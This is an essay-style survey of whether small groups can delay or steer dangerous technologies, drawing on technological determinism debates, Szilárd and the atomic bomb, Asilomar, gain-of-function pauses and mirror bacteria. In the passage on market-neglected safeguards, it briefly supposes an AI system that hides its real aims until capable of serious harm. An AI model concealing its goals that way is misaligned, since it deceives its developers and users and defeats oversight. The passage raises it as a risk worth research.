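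The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and no country has allowed human cloning to become an established practice. Barnett and colleagues respond that Americans could do without nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. They add that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or even centuries to give a country any advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better test of whether a technology can be stopped, because nothing can replace them. Many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. The researchers also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers got around, and American controls on encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

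Drago objects that this makes their theory unfalsifiable, because they can say of any technology people gave up that it wasn't important enough. He is right about the past cases, where they judge the advantage after the fact. But his objection is weaker against their prediction about AI, since most people already expect AI to bring large economic and military advantages.

The harder question is whether fully autonomous AI has a substitute. Drago hopes that AI which helps people do their jobs can compete with AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues argue that it can't, using the example of cleaning rooms. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. This is a good argument about cost, and it probably holds for most office work too. It is weaker where customers insist on a person or the law requires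 one, and it doesn't show that the robots must all work for one company or have goals of their own.

Nuclear weapons are a mixed example, because the countries that gave up their programmes changed who has the weapons but not whether they exist. According to Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), also by Maas, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Most of the countries that gave up their nuclear programmes did without a weapon that Barnett and colleagues consider irreplaceable, although some could rely on an ally's bombs.

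Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay and restraint, many of which still need proper study. Some look doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time explain it at least as well. In other cases the technology seemed too expensive, or officials quarrelled. He finds only a few in which people held back because of the risks, a treaty or public pressure.

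Maas also thinks that history books give too gloomy a picture, because weapons that were built get much more attention than weapons that were not. There may be many more cases of restraint than anyone has recorded. But he expects restraint to be difficult for AI. It was easier in the past when the benefits were distant and uncertain, when there was nothing to sell along the way, and when a single institution controlled the work. AI companies already make money from the systems they have built.

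### Why competition matters so much

Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published an analysis of technological determinism in 2015 and later explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He divides determinism into several claims, some much easier to accept than others. One is that people can pursue political goals through design, as with the wide, straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. Another is that large systems gain momentum. For example, once American cities had spread out around the car, it became hard to give them dense, walkable centres. A third claim, from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is that unintended consequences change society in ways that nobody chose.

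The boldest claim is about patterns that seem to continue whatever individuals do. For example, the number of transistors on a chip grew so steadily for decades that engineers could predict it years ahead.

Historians who study particular inventions in detail tend to reject determinism, because they find people arguing, making mistakes and choosing between designs. Those who study whole centuries tend to find trends. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale. He compares them to scientists studying water, who can explain ripples by wind and thrown stones but need the Moon to explain the tides, and for a long time nobody knew how the Moon could pull on the sea.

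Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition explains the long trends. When one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose ground. His main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says the technology was forgotten, which is probably an exaggeration, since farmers kept some guns for hunting and protecting crops. But for about 200 years Japan did without most of the weapons that European armies were developing. In 1853, Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within 15 years Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

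Japan had so long to choose because it was an island and hard to invade. Competition can also be economic. Britain kept small, local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, until they became too expensive compared with a national grid. On this account, people have the most freedom when their rivals are weak or far away, when a technology brings little advantage, or when its benefits take a long time to appear. Competition limits that freedom most over long periods.

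AI companies are close competitors, and so are the United States and China. Dafoe's theory therefore gives good reason to doubt that thirty people could stop advanced AI. But competition only pushes people towards things they expect to benefit from. No country gains an advantage by making mirror life if the organisms would kill its own citizens too. The same is true of an AI system that its makers can't control. Companies race to build more capable systems because they expect to stay in control of them, so good evidence that they would lose control could change what they do.

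Beliefs about inevitability can affect the race too. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises forecasts in which society drifts into disaster without anyone resisting. He argues that people respond to what they think is happening, and gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to. An AI race could work the same way. If every company is sure that the others will go ahead, each has a reason to hurry, even if all of them would rather slow down. Convincing companies that they can check on each other would reduce that pressure but not remove it, because a company that hurried in secret could still gain an advantage.

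### Five things a group might change

The inevitability argument is mostly about whether a technology will come. A group might also change when it comes, whether safeguards come first, what form it takes and who controls it.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology. Their case for working on automation depends on this, because they want AI to arrive sooner so that more people live to benefit from its medical discoveries. If their company can speed up AI, other people can presumably delay it or develop safeguards sooner.

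In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy reaches a similar position with a different argument. The number of possible technologies is enormous, since even 100 components can be combined in threes in 161,700 ways. Inventors try only some of the combinations, often for accidental reasons, and those that get an early lead attract most of the later investment. But only a small share of the combinations may be useful, and people can find the same law of nature in many ways. Clancy concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones will probably be invented eventually.

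An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose someone will certainly build an AI system that can do any office job. If nobody intervenes, the system arrives at the start of 2035, and a safeguard that makes it completely safe arrives two years later. Each year that people use the system without the safeguard carries a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe.

| What the group changes | What happens | Total chance of catastrophe |
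|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The system arrives in 2035 and the safeguard in 2037 | 4% |
| When the system comes | It arrives in 2036, and the safeguard still arrives in 2037 | 2% |
| The order | The safeguard arrives in 2034, before the system | 0% |
| The form | Engineers choose a design that is easier to inspect, which halves the yearly risk | 2% |
| Whose hands it is in | A careful company builds it first and limits its use, which cuts the yearly risk to 0.5% | 1% |

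The system exists by 2036 in every row, so a determinist who predicted its arrival would be right each time, but the chance of catastrophe varies from 4% to zero.

The group also doesn't need to change the course of history much. In this example, the thirty researchers could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points if they had the safeguard ready less than three weeks sooner. If the yearly risk were 0.2% instead of 2%, they would need to have it ready about six months sooner.

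The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. If researchers must study the finished system for two years to develop the safeguard, postponing the system until 2036 also postpones the safeguard until 2038, and the risk stays at 4%. A delay helps most when safety research can go ahead without the newest systems, or when governments need the time to prepare.

Delays in AI may also be short. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later. Dafoe notes that some of the basic ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were powerful enough to use them. If nobody had thought of those ideas earlier, somebody probably would have soon after computing became cheap, because any doctoral student could then have tried them. Drago, however, thinks that OpenAI's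 early donors, who expected no return, and Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models brought advanced AI decades closer. He gives no calculation, and if computing power was the main obstacle, those choices probably saved years rather than decades.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller mostly agrees with determinism but thinks the route to the end point matters. Britain was always going to lose most of its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. With existential risks, a bad route may also mean that humanity doesn't survive to reach the end point.

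### Seat belts before cars

Bostrom called the idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive "differential technological development". Its supporters try to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. They don't have to stop the dangerous ones for good.

Dafoe gives the example of seat belts. They don't depend on the petrol engine, so people could have had them ready before the first cars, but they waited for decades. He also includes defences prepared in advance, such as a vaccine against a disease that hasn't yet spread, and substitutes that make a harmful technology unnecessary. Substitutes later replaced CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, on a large scale.

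Drago's best evidence that people can change the order on purpose is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power long before either could compete with coal, and both now can. This is a good answer to the claim that markets alone decide which technologies succeed. The example is less encouraging for a small group, because the change took decades of public money from many countries. A few dozen people might persuade a government to spend such sums, but they couldn't provide the money themselves.

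Dafoe supports differential development but thinks it is harder than it sounds. It requires finding two technically possible paths and predicting which will have better results. Finding the paths is so hard that anyone who could reliably tell which technology would work next could make a fortune. Predicting the results is hard because a technology leads to further technologies, with effects that nobody foresees. Seat belts are an easy case because they have few effects beyond holding people in their seats.

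He also points out that companies would pay for some of the work anyway, such as making AI systems do what users ask, because a chatbot that ignores its instructions is a bad product. People worried about AI safety helped to develop a technique for training models on human ratings of their answers. Dafoe suggests that without their work, companies might have developed it about two years later. Like Ana's one-year lead, those two years matter most if the danger comes soon.

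The competition that makes dangerous technologies hard to stop can also delay some safeguards. A company has a strong reason to fix a fault that its customers notice. It has much less reason to guard against one that will appear only in future systems, or that will mostly harm people who never bought the product. Dafoe suggests looking for the problems that the market won't solve in time. His example is a system that hides its real aims. Such a system might satisfy every customer until it was capable of serious harm, so its developer would lose no sales before then by leaving the problem unsolved.

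## What did the physicists who foresaw the atomic bomb achieve?

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a few scientists trying to steer a dangerous technology while governments raced to build it. Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, the year he fled Germany and twelve years before Hiroshima. Katja Grace studied his efforts to reduce the danger and published her findings through MIRI in 2015. According to MIRI's summary, *New report*, Szilárd's predictions were often right, but most of what he did had less effect than people think.

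Szilárd and his colleagues faced two dangers that called for opposite actions. The Allies had to hurry in case Germany got the bomb first, but hurrying brought closer an arms race that could end civilisation, which may have been the worse danger.

### A secret patent

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron hits an atom, which releases two or more neutrons that hit other atoms, and so on until the material gives off an enormous amount of energy. Szilárd applied for a British patent on the idea in 1934, and in 1936 he gave the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret.

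Historians disagree about what Szilárd wanted from his patent. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes it as the only way a scientist could then control how others used his work. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilárd wanted to attract the attention of officials who might pay for research, since a secret military patent had to pass through them. The officials weren't interested, according to Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*.

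The officials had good reason. The patent described what would happen if an element gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, but Szilárd didn't know of any that did. He wanted to begin his search with iridium, which is fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table. If the officials had paid for a better search, the result might have been worse. Hargittai writes in *Leo Szilard* that Szilárd was later glad he hadn't started looking in Britain, because a discovery there might have given Germany the bomb first.

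The patent also couldn't stop other people from having the idea. In December 1938, Otto Hahn in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Ord (2022) says in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that within about a week of the news becoming public, three more physicists had independently thought of a chain reaction. This ended Szilárd's lead of more than five years. Without the patent, events would probably have gone much the same way, except that Szilárd might have been less ready to act in 1939.

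### The campaign to stop publication

Physicists now needed to know whether fission releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilárd, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the subject quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilárd also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, saying he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

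The number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished, so Szilárd and his friends tried again. They proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Within a few weeks, Szilárd's group had promises of support from two prominent British physicists, a rival laboratory in Washington and Niels Bohr, the most famous nuclear physicist of the time. They had also brought in the editor of *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

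Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press report had also convinced the French that the Washington laboratory had already revealed the secret. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

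On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments almost at once, and both governments began research. The French paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

The pact would probably have gained some months, but not several years. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this experiment in early 1939, so their silence would have kept the number out of print for a while. The pact would have needed to last only about five months, because physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing such work after war broke out in September. But it couldn't have stopped German physicists from measuring the number themselves, and they already had a reason to. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, it was common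 knowledge in 1939 that a powerful bomb had come closer.

### Graphite

Szilárd had more success in keeping research secret in 1940. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon, in the form of graphite, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him to keep this secret too, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilárd's side and Fermi gave way. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper on how to make the element now called plutonium, without realising that it offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilárd persuaded him to delay publication.

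In June another physicist, Gregory Breit, got American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The government was not involved. The editor of *Physical Review* released the withheld papers in 1946 (APS News, 2024).

German physicists measured graphite badly and concluded it absorbed too many neutrons. They chose heavy water instead, which was very scarce, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but Ord points out that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. Soviet scientists also missed a paper from June 1940 in which a team in California reported the first step towards plutonium. They found it three years later, after their spies had told them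 what to look for.

The German project had larger problems. Half of the German nuclear physicists cited by other scientists before 1933 had emigrated. Those who stayed never pressed the government for a programme on the American scale, even after an experiment in April 1942 showed that a working reactor was within reach. Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project was so far behind for other reasons.

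He was still right to try. In 1940 nobody could know that Germany's bomb project would fail, and secrecy only delayed a few papers and annoyed some physicists. Withholding the graphite result was worth that even if publishing it had only one chance in a thousand of giving Hitler a bomb.

### Einstein's letter

Besides trying to slow Germany down, Szilárd urged America to move faster. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. Alexander Sachs, an adviser to Roosevelt, delivered it in October. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, dated 19 October 1939, Roosevelt says he has set up a board to investigate. By November the board had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, according to the Library of Congress (2020).

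After this letter, the United States spent only $15 million on work towards the bomb from October 1939 to late 1942. It spent $1.8 billion, 120 times as much, in the following three years. Popular histories still often treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, and the Nuclear Museum says there is "no doubt" that it was vital.

Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected the date of the bomb. The Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into uranium, and he expects that some part of the government would soon have formed a similar committee. By 1941, the Americans had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that a bomb would take too much effort to be worth attempting during the war. He allows that the committee may have kept some physicists working on uranium who would otherwise have done other war work. Grace also finds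 that the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the work. It may even have slowed the work, because its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed away the British report that eventually changed American minds.

### Six pages from Birmingham

That report grew out of a memorandum that two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote at the University of Birmingham in March 1940. They calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily, whereas others had assumed it would need tons of uranium. Their estimate was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but they were right that an aircraft could carry a bomb.

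Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, contrasts Frisch and Peierls's six-page memorandum with the "indigestible" material that Sachs had taken to Roosevelt. A politician with some interest in science could follow even its technical half. As enemy aliens, Frisch and Peierls had little access to officials, so they gave the memorandum to their head of department, Mark Oliphant, who passed it to a government science adviser. Britain then set up the MAUD Committee, a group of leading physicists. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the two men couldn't join the committee because they were refugees, but its chairman arranged for them to advise it.

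In July 1941 the committee reported that ten kilograms would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. By September, Churchill and his military chiefs had accepted its advice. Oliphant flew to America to find out why nobody had replied to the report, and won over several influential scientists. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* adds that Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research, had received a draft in July through another office. Bush took control of the work from Briggs and expanded it.

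Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States could have finished a bomb during the war without British help. Frisch and Peierls's design depended on fast neutrons, which the American programme had overlooked for two years, and Ord finds no good evidence that the Germans ever considered them. The official American history called Britain's technical contribution "practically nil", but that judgement concerns the engineering, not who convinced the Americans to start. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that British help was "not vital", but also that without Britain's interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

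If Ord is right, two people with no official position had one of the largest counterfactual impacts in the history of technology, by making a dangerous weapon arrive sooner. They had a good reason, since they saw no defence against a German bomb except the threat of another. Frisch later said the idea was fairly obvious and some German had very probably had it too. But the two physicists' work also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. A Soviet agent in London sent a summary of the MAUD report to Moscow in September 1941, about when American scientists first learned of it. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

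### The Franck report and Szilárd's petition

Germany surrendered in May 1945, which removed many scientists' reason for building the bomb. At the project's Chicago laboratory, the physicist James Franck led a committee of seven, including Szilárd. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many nations. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

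Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Franck left it with an assistant. The physicist Arthur Compton had added a note saying that Franck's committee had overlooked the lives the bomb might save. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, while Arms Control Wonk (2011) says that he and his advisers found the report's case unpersuasive. In either case the report came late, because the committee advising on the bomb had already recommended on 1 June that it be used without warning. On 16 June that committee's four scientific advisers, Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, said they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

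Szilárd then wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Szilárd and 69 others at Chicago signed the final version on 17 July. Hargittai's description of them as prominent fits a few, such as the physicist Eugene Wigner, but at least 18 of the 70 were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles. At Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.

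Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, and he held on to it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). James Byrnes, the politician who Ord says blocked the petition, had turned down an earlier memorandum. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when they had left the project. Few of the signers worked on weapons again.

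The two documents therefore had no visible effect on the decision. It is also unclear whether success would have made the world safer. Teller argued in July 1945 that using the bomb might show people how terrible it was and so help prevent a nuclear war. Szilárd had made much the same argument to Bush in January 1944. A demonstration might have led to an agreement, or left governments less afraid of a weapon they had never seen destroy a city.

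Some members of the Franck committee helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which still warns the public about nuclear war and other threats to civilisation.

### Pugwash and the treaties

Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. They were answering a manifesto against hydrogen bombs that Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had issued two years earlier. The Pugwash conferences became a regular channel between Western and Soviet scientists, and the organisation behind them shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

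Supporters often credit the Pugwash meetings with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The American and Soviet governments had argued for years about inspections, which they needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. In 1962, scientists from both countries suggested sealed, automatic earthquake detectors at a Pugwash meeting, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three. This is good evidence that an idea from Pugwash reached Khrushchev. But the 1963 treaty didn't cover underground tests, so it didn't need the detectors.

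The treaty also had other causes. It followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both governments. The political scientist Graham Allison, quoted by the Harvard Kennedy School, gives much of the intellectual credit to the economist Thomas Schelling and his work on how enemies can cooperate. Scientists had also put public pressure on governments. In *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, Glaser (2025) recalls that the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov warned in 1958 of long-term harm from fallout, and that the chemist Linus Pauling protested outside the White House. Glaser considers public pressure key to past successes in reducing the nuclear threat. If he is right, the private meetings may have supplied technical answers to politicians who already wanted a treaty.

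The evidence of influence on later treaties has a similar weakness. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who helped to create Pugwash, visited the Soviet Union 42 times and advised three presidents. Harvard says that his ideas contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against missiles. That is plausible, but Harvard is praising its own professor, and because Doty also advised presidents directly, it is hard to say how much the unofficial meetings added. The participants also did not all want the same thing. Szilárd told Pugwash meetings in the late 1950s that the world had become more stable now that both sides were heavily armed.

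### Rivalry, secrecy and access

Governments mostly listened to the physicists when their advice offered an advantage over an enemy. This fits the argument that competition makes weapons hard to hold back, but the physicists' access to officials also mattered. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why the scientists failed to influence how America used the bomb. He accepts a weaker claim, that people who want to affect decisions reliably need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with, but isn't fully convinced by the report's strongest claim, that they must make the decisions themselves.

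Bohr's experience supports the weaker claim. In 1944 he proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. According to Ord, he persuaded Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill, but Churchill rejected the idea at once. Bohr had better access to leaders than Szilárd ever did, but he needed both men to agree and convinced only one. The four scientific advisers also had access, and they recommended using the bomb.

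Secrecy helped the physicists in 1940, but in 1945 it hurt them by keeping Szilárd's warning from spreading. By the end of the war, most people on the project didn't know that they were building a bomb, so they couldn't sign a petition about it. Wellerstein traces the army's system of secrecy back to the one that Szilárd and Breit had started among scientists.

Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the project's most frightening calculation. In 1942 Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. A few colleagues worked through the physics and concluded, correctly, that it couldn't happen. But in 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the force that scientists from Los Alamos had calculated.

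A small group had much more success in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and its weapons were at risk of theft or sale. The physicist Ashton Carter and his colleagues at Harvard wrote a short report in plain language and briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who got a law through Congress that December. The programme it created received $400 million a year and eliminated more than 7,000 warheads. Harvard calls the report decisive, but it may be overstating its own staff's role. Carter was also asking for something that served American interests and that the new Russian government was willing to accept. In 1993 he joined the Pentagon and ran the programme himself.

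## Have biologists managed to hold back dangerous research?

Biologists have stopped dangerous experiments several times, at least for a while, but it is harder to tell whether this prevented any harm. Their task was easier than that of the physicists of the 1940s, who tried to influence decisions about a weapon their governments badly wanted. The experiments were ones that mainly the biologists and their colleagues wanted to do.

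### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some of them feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee of eleven scientists under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

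Berg later reported that laboratories everywhere kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. In Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human", though people often hold it up as a model of how scientists can govern themselves. Nobel laureates argued on both sides. Campos says the participants started on guidelines only after lawyers at the meeting mentioned liability, and that they hardly discussed the people the technology would affect.

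They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned this into rules. The riskiest permitted experiments needed sealed laboratories, and many others needed weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab.

The NIH soon began to loosen the rules. Two of its scientists, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, led experiments that put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice caught the infection far less readily than from the virus itself. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted the great majority of recombinant DNA experiments from the rules.

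James Watson, who shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it. Zadeh quotes his complaint in *The Doomsday Organism* that colleagues were delaying research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". Watson later said he would rather eat grams of the engineered bacteria than let a neighbour's dog lick him.

He was probably right about the danger from ordinary experiments. Fifty years of recombinant DNA research have caused no known epidemic, and the strict rules can't explain this, because they applied for only a few of those years. The record is weaker evidence about the riskiest experiments, such as giving drug resistance to disease-causing bacteria, because those still need special approval. The pause was nevertheless reasonable in 1974, when nobody had done the mouse experiments. It delayed some laboratories by less than a year, though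 the rules that followed slowed others for longer.

### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. Supporters of this kind of work, known as gain-of-function research, wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in wild birds. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that someone might use the published methods to make a weapon.

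In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. The pause gave governments time to write rules for such research, but *Nature* and *Science* published the two teams' results in full during it, and the experiments resumed afterwards.

The next attempt came from outside the field. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That July, 18 scientists and other scholars met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for researchers to stop creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly weighed the risks. Hundreds more added their names. The founders of this Cambridge Working Group included David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, who both later signed the warning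 about mirror life.

The group's members and the flu researchers gave estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of at least three million. Inglesby and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, another founder, estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. If ten laboratories did the work for ten years, the chance would be between 1% and 10%. Fouchier replied that with precautions like those in his own laboratory, an accident of this kind would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used accident rates from laboratories in general, while Fouchier had multiplied together the effects of his safeguards, which is valid only if they don't tend to fail at the same time.

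In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. The decision came three months after the group's statement, but also three months after the accidents, which had embarrassed the government on their own. The pause affected about twenty projects, and the NIH soon exempted roughly half of them.

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that many papers then appeared at once, as if work "had continued in the background". This is her impression rather than a count, and some of the papers may have described exempted projects or work funded by other countries. The pause covered only US government funding, so scientists could have continued with other money without breaking any rule.

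Restrictions returned after the COVID-19 pandemic, when many American politicians came to suspect that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to stop paying for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The NIH suspended projects in June, and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) says they would remain suspended until agencies had set up the new review system. The Cambridge Working Group had wanted a pause while experts studied the risks. Twelve years later the government prohibited the funding outright, but public anger about the pandemic probably contributed more to that decision than anything the group had written.

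### What a mirror bacterium might do

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same versions, with right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite version of each. It couldn't evolve from existing life, because a cell with only some of its parts reversed wouldn't work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, James Smith, who directs a non-profit called the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, compared this to a country changing the side of the road it drives on, where one car can't usefully switch by itself.

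A mirror bacterium should work as well as an ordinary one in isolation, and the danger comes from how it would interact with everything else. Immune systems detect bacteria with receptors that fit the shapes of particular molecules, as a glove fits a hand, so a reversed molecule would fit badly or not at all. Some people are born with a defect that stops one large group of these receptors from working properly. Smith says that about 30% of them die before age two, even though the rest of their immune system is intact.

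Animals and plants rely on similar recognition, so one mirror bacterium might infect a very wide range of species. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria in soil and seawater couldn't reproduce in it, and many of the tiny animals that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. The mirror bacterium would probably grow slowly, because it couldn't use much of the food other bacteria live on. But some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. If it found enough of those and almost nothing killed it, its numbers would still increase.

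Adamala, Agashe and colleagues made the danger widely known with their 2024 article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. They say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They think medicines and resistant crops could protect only some people and some fields, and nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

They also reject the solution adopted at Asilomar. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical that exists only in the laboratory, much as they weakened *E. coli* in the 1970s. But a single failure might be permanent. Such safeguards sometimes fail, laboratories have accidents, and once a safe version existed, someone else could remove its safeguards fairly easily.

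### How 38 people came to sign

The idea that mirror life might be dangerous dates back to at least 1992, when a group of chemists pointed out in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. A team had by then made the first mirror-image protein. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the 1992 advice to consider these matters in detail "before getting started". Hardly anyone did, because building such an organism seemed impossibly far off. A magazine article raised the danger again in 2010.

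In February 2019 the US National Science Foundation brought about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists to a conference centre in Virginia to think of exciting projects to fund. Mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes. Glass recalls that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended. The foundation then gave about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota to work towards mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related research.

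In the same year, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological dangers. Someone on its biosecurity staff had suggested including mirror life. Esvelt had helped invent gene drives, which can spread an engineered gene through a wild population, and had argued publicly for limits on their use. The more he read about mirror life, the more it worried him. In February 2022 he explained his reasoning to Relman over dinner near Washington, hoping Relman would find a mistake.

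Relman couldn't find one, so he took the problem to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists. None had considered it before, and none could reassure him. He then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate in Chicago, and a group that came to include Adamala. Through late 2023 and early 2024, they asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist in Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps that trigger their production. Glass, whose work on synthetic cells might one day help someone build a mirror bacterium, said the discussions left him "feeling ill".

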